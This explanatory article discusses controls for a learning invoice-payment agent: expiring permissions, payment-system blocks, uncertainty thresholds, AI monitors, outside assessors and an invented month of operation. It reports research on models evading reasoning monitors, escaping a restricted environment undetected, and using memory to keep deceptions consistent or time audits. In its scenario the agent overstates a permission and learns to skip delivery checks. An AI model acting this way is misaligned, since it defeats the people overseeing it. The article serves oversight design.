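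An easier option is for the firm to enforce its most important rules outside the agent. For example, its payment system can block payments to a new account until the clerk records a phone call. The agent can't learn to bypass this rule as long as it doesn't have permission to change the payment system's settings or record the call itself. But somebody has to think of each rule first, and this one wouldn't stop the agent from paying a duplicate bill to a supplier's usual account.

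### Permissions with a scope and an expiry date

An agent can also go wrong by treating an old permission as if it still applied. Ding and colleagues propose storing more than the content of each memory. Their format has eight fields, shown here for the clerk's exception in March:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Pay the overdue Harker invoice to the new account now |
| Authority | The clerk |
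| Scope | This invoice only |
| Mutability | Locked |
| Provenance | The clerk's message, after she phoned Harker |
| Recoverability | A link to the resulting payment |
| Type | A commitment to one action, not a general policy |
| Time | 14 March |

Most memory systems explicitly store only the value. Ding and colleagues want the program to enforce a rule that permissions can narrow over time but never silently broaden. Under that rule, the agent could have shortened the entry in April but couldn't have turned it into a permission covering all regular suppliers.

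This works only if the fields are right. If the agent fills them in, it could overstate the scope, as it did with the clerk's instruction in March. It would be safer for the clerk to select "this invoice only" on a form.

Permissions should usually expire, but the agent shouldn't forget a fact, such as that Harker bills in halves, just because three months have passed. It could check whether the fact is still true. If permissions expired very quickly, approval fatigue would return, because the clerk would have to keep renewing routine ones.

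The firm can also let the agent prepare an action but not complete it. In Abbas and colleagues' example, a customer-service agent may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. The invoice agent could do nearly all its work without direct access to the bank account.

### When the agent has to ask

Some rules make the agent ask when it is unsure. Abbas and colleagues describe these with an uncertainty score u(x) and a threshold τ. The agent handles a case itself only if u(x) ≤ τ, which gives

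coverage = Pr(u(x) ≤ τ)

risk = E[loss | u(x) ≤ τ]

Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles alone, and risk is the average loss on those cases. Lowering τ sends more cases to the clerk. If the score is good at identifying likely mistakes, the agent should make mistakes on a smaller share of the cases it keeps. Suppose the agent makes four mistakes per thousand invoices when it handles 98% of them alone, and 3.9 per thousand when it handles 90%. The clerk has five times as many invoices to review, but the agent's error rate barely falls.

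Even a good uncertainty score may miss a false memory. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent can be confident in a plan based on an outdated record. In their four-task sequences, having the agent ask questions when it was uncertain produced correct and safe results on only 6.2% of the later tasks. The invoice agent likewise had no obvious reason to doubt the payment to Harker's impostor.

The firm therefore also needs rules based on what could go wrong. No matter how confident it is, the agent might have to ask before paying a new account, spending more than a set amount or taking any other step it can't undo. These rules are easy to check, but each one takes some of the clerk's attention.

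### Monitoring by other AI systems

Another AI system can read much more than the clerk can. Usually, one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A monitor that detects a problem can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

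A monitor can inspect an agent's stored notes as well as its actions. For example, a monitor checking a single invoice might accept a skipped phone check, but the notes could show that the agent has exempted four suppliers from phone checks since March.

Memory could also help an agent avoid oversight. DeChant warns that an agent could use it to keep a deception consistent or to learn when audits happen. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. A scratchpad for reasoning is a crude form of memory, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that keep notes for months.

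In AISI's newest results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less to check if the model can do more without writing anything down.

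In another test, AISI had models try to leave a restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so these figures don't show how often undetected escapes would happen in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

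Anthropic has similar concerns about relying on what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company increasingly wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some monitors that use tools to translate this activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors would probably work better on an agent with frozen weights than on one whose internal patterns change every night.

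The invoice agent's monitor also shouldn't treat the agent's notes as instructions. Otherwise, it might find the rule about overdue invoices there and conclude that the payment to the fraudster was allowed. It should judge each payment by the firm's original instructions and use the notes only as evidence of what the agent has learned.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

A firm that buys an agent can't easily check the vendor's monitors, and the vendor has an interest in saying they work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

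monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out what such assessors should check. They propose testing specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. This seems more informative than asking whether a company has a monitoring system, because a good monitor is no help with agents it doesn't cover. Apollo Research, which developed this approach, is also one of the organisations that would do the assessing.

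Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators should get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. It also proposes publishing a measure of how well people oversee the company's agents. The Oxford initiative suggests that regulators could watch a learning model's behaviour in real time.

Outside assessors can notice things that a company's public reports leave out, as METR did at Anthropic, though only on the company's terms. Because they examine the vendor's systems, they can't tell the firm whether its own agent wrote a bad note about Harker in April.

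### One month with the invoice agent

Suppose the firm introduces the following arrangements on 1 June, when the agent's notes already include the rule about overdue invoices. The agent will handle about 420 invoices that month. All figures are invented.

- The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent learns only by writing text notes.
- A log that the agent can't edit records each payment, the notes the agent used for it, and every change to those notes.
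- The payment system blocks payments to new accounts until the clerk records a phone call. It blocks payments above $10,000 until the finance manager signs.
- Each exception the clerk makes covers one invoice and then expires.
- Every Friday, a program gives a copy of the agent its current notes and tests it on 500 old invoices and a new set of fake requests to change bank details.
- A second model compares payments with the firm's original instructions and sends the clerk ten a week to review.

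On Tuesday of the first week, the fraudster sends an email in Harker's name. The agent finds its rule about overdue invoices and prepares the payment, but the payment system blocks it because the account is new. The clerk phones Harker on the number she already had and learns that the email was fake. She has the program remove notes one at a time, and the agent stops trying to pay once that rule is gone. The log began only in June, so it can't show where the rule came from. She searches for similar notes, finds two more, and corrects all three. The program then repeats the tests.

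In the second week, Harker starts sending one invoice per order instead of two, and the agent holds one while it waits for the second. It asks the clerk, she explains the change, and it updates its note. The remaining Harker invoices that month go through without her help.

In the third week, the Friday test shows that the agent decides 20 of the 500 old invoices (4%) differently from the January version. The firm's limit is 3%, so the program suspends that week's new notes until the clerk has looked at them. Sixteen of the changes follow from Harker's new billing, and the clerk updates the test to allow for them. In the other four, the agent pays without a delivery record, because those records have been arriving late and it has learned not to wait. The finance manager decides that the firm won't accept this for orders above $500. The agent has already paid $900 for goods that never arrived,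 so the clerk has to ask the supplier for a refund.

In the fourth week, a supplier accidentally sends the same $400 bill twice under different numbers. The account is familiar and the amount is small, and the second model doesn't choose either payment for review. The agent pays both, and nobody notices until the supplier's statement arrives in July.

| The clerk's work in June | Time |
|---|---|
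| Five phone calls about new bank details | 50 minutes |
| Eight questions from the agent | 40 minutes |
| Forty payments chosen for review | 2 hours |
| Reading changed notes each Friday | 1 hour |
| Investigating the fraud attempt and the failed test | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Total | 7 hours |

If she spent five minutes checking each of the 420 payments, it would take 35 hours. She might catch the duplicate bill, but she would have to stay alert through hundreds of invoices with nothing wrong.

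People still made several decisions in June, for different reasons:

| Decision | Why a person made it | Could this change? |
|---|---|---|
| How to handle Harker's new billing | The agent lacked the information | Yes, if Harker explained it directly or the agent worked it out |
| Whether the new bank account was genuine | The firm needed a check independent of the email and the agent's notes | Perhaps, if the bank could confirm who owned the account |
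| Whether to pay without a delivery record | The firm had to decide how much risk to accept | Only within limits that the firm sets |
| Whether to approve payments above $10,000 | Somebody had to take responsibility for spending the money | The firm could raise the limit, but somebody would have to authorise that |
| Whether to correct the notes, restore old ones or stop the agent | The agent's own judgement was in question | Software could pause the agent, but somebody would have to answer for restarting it |
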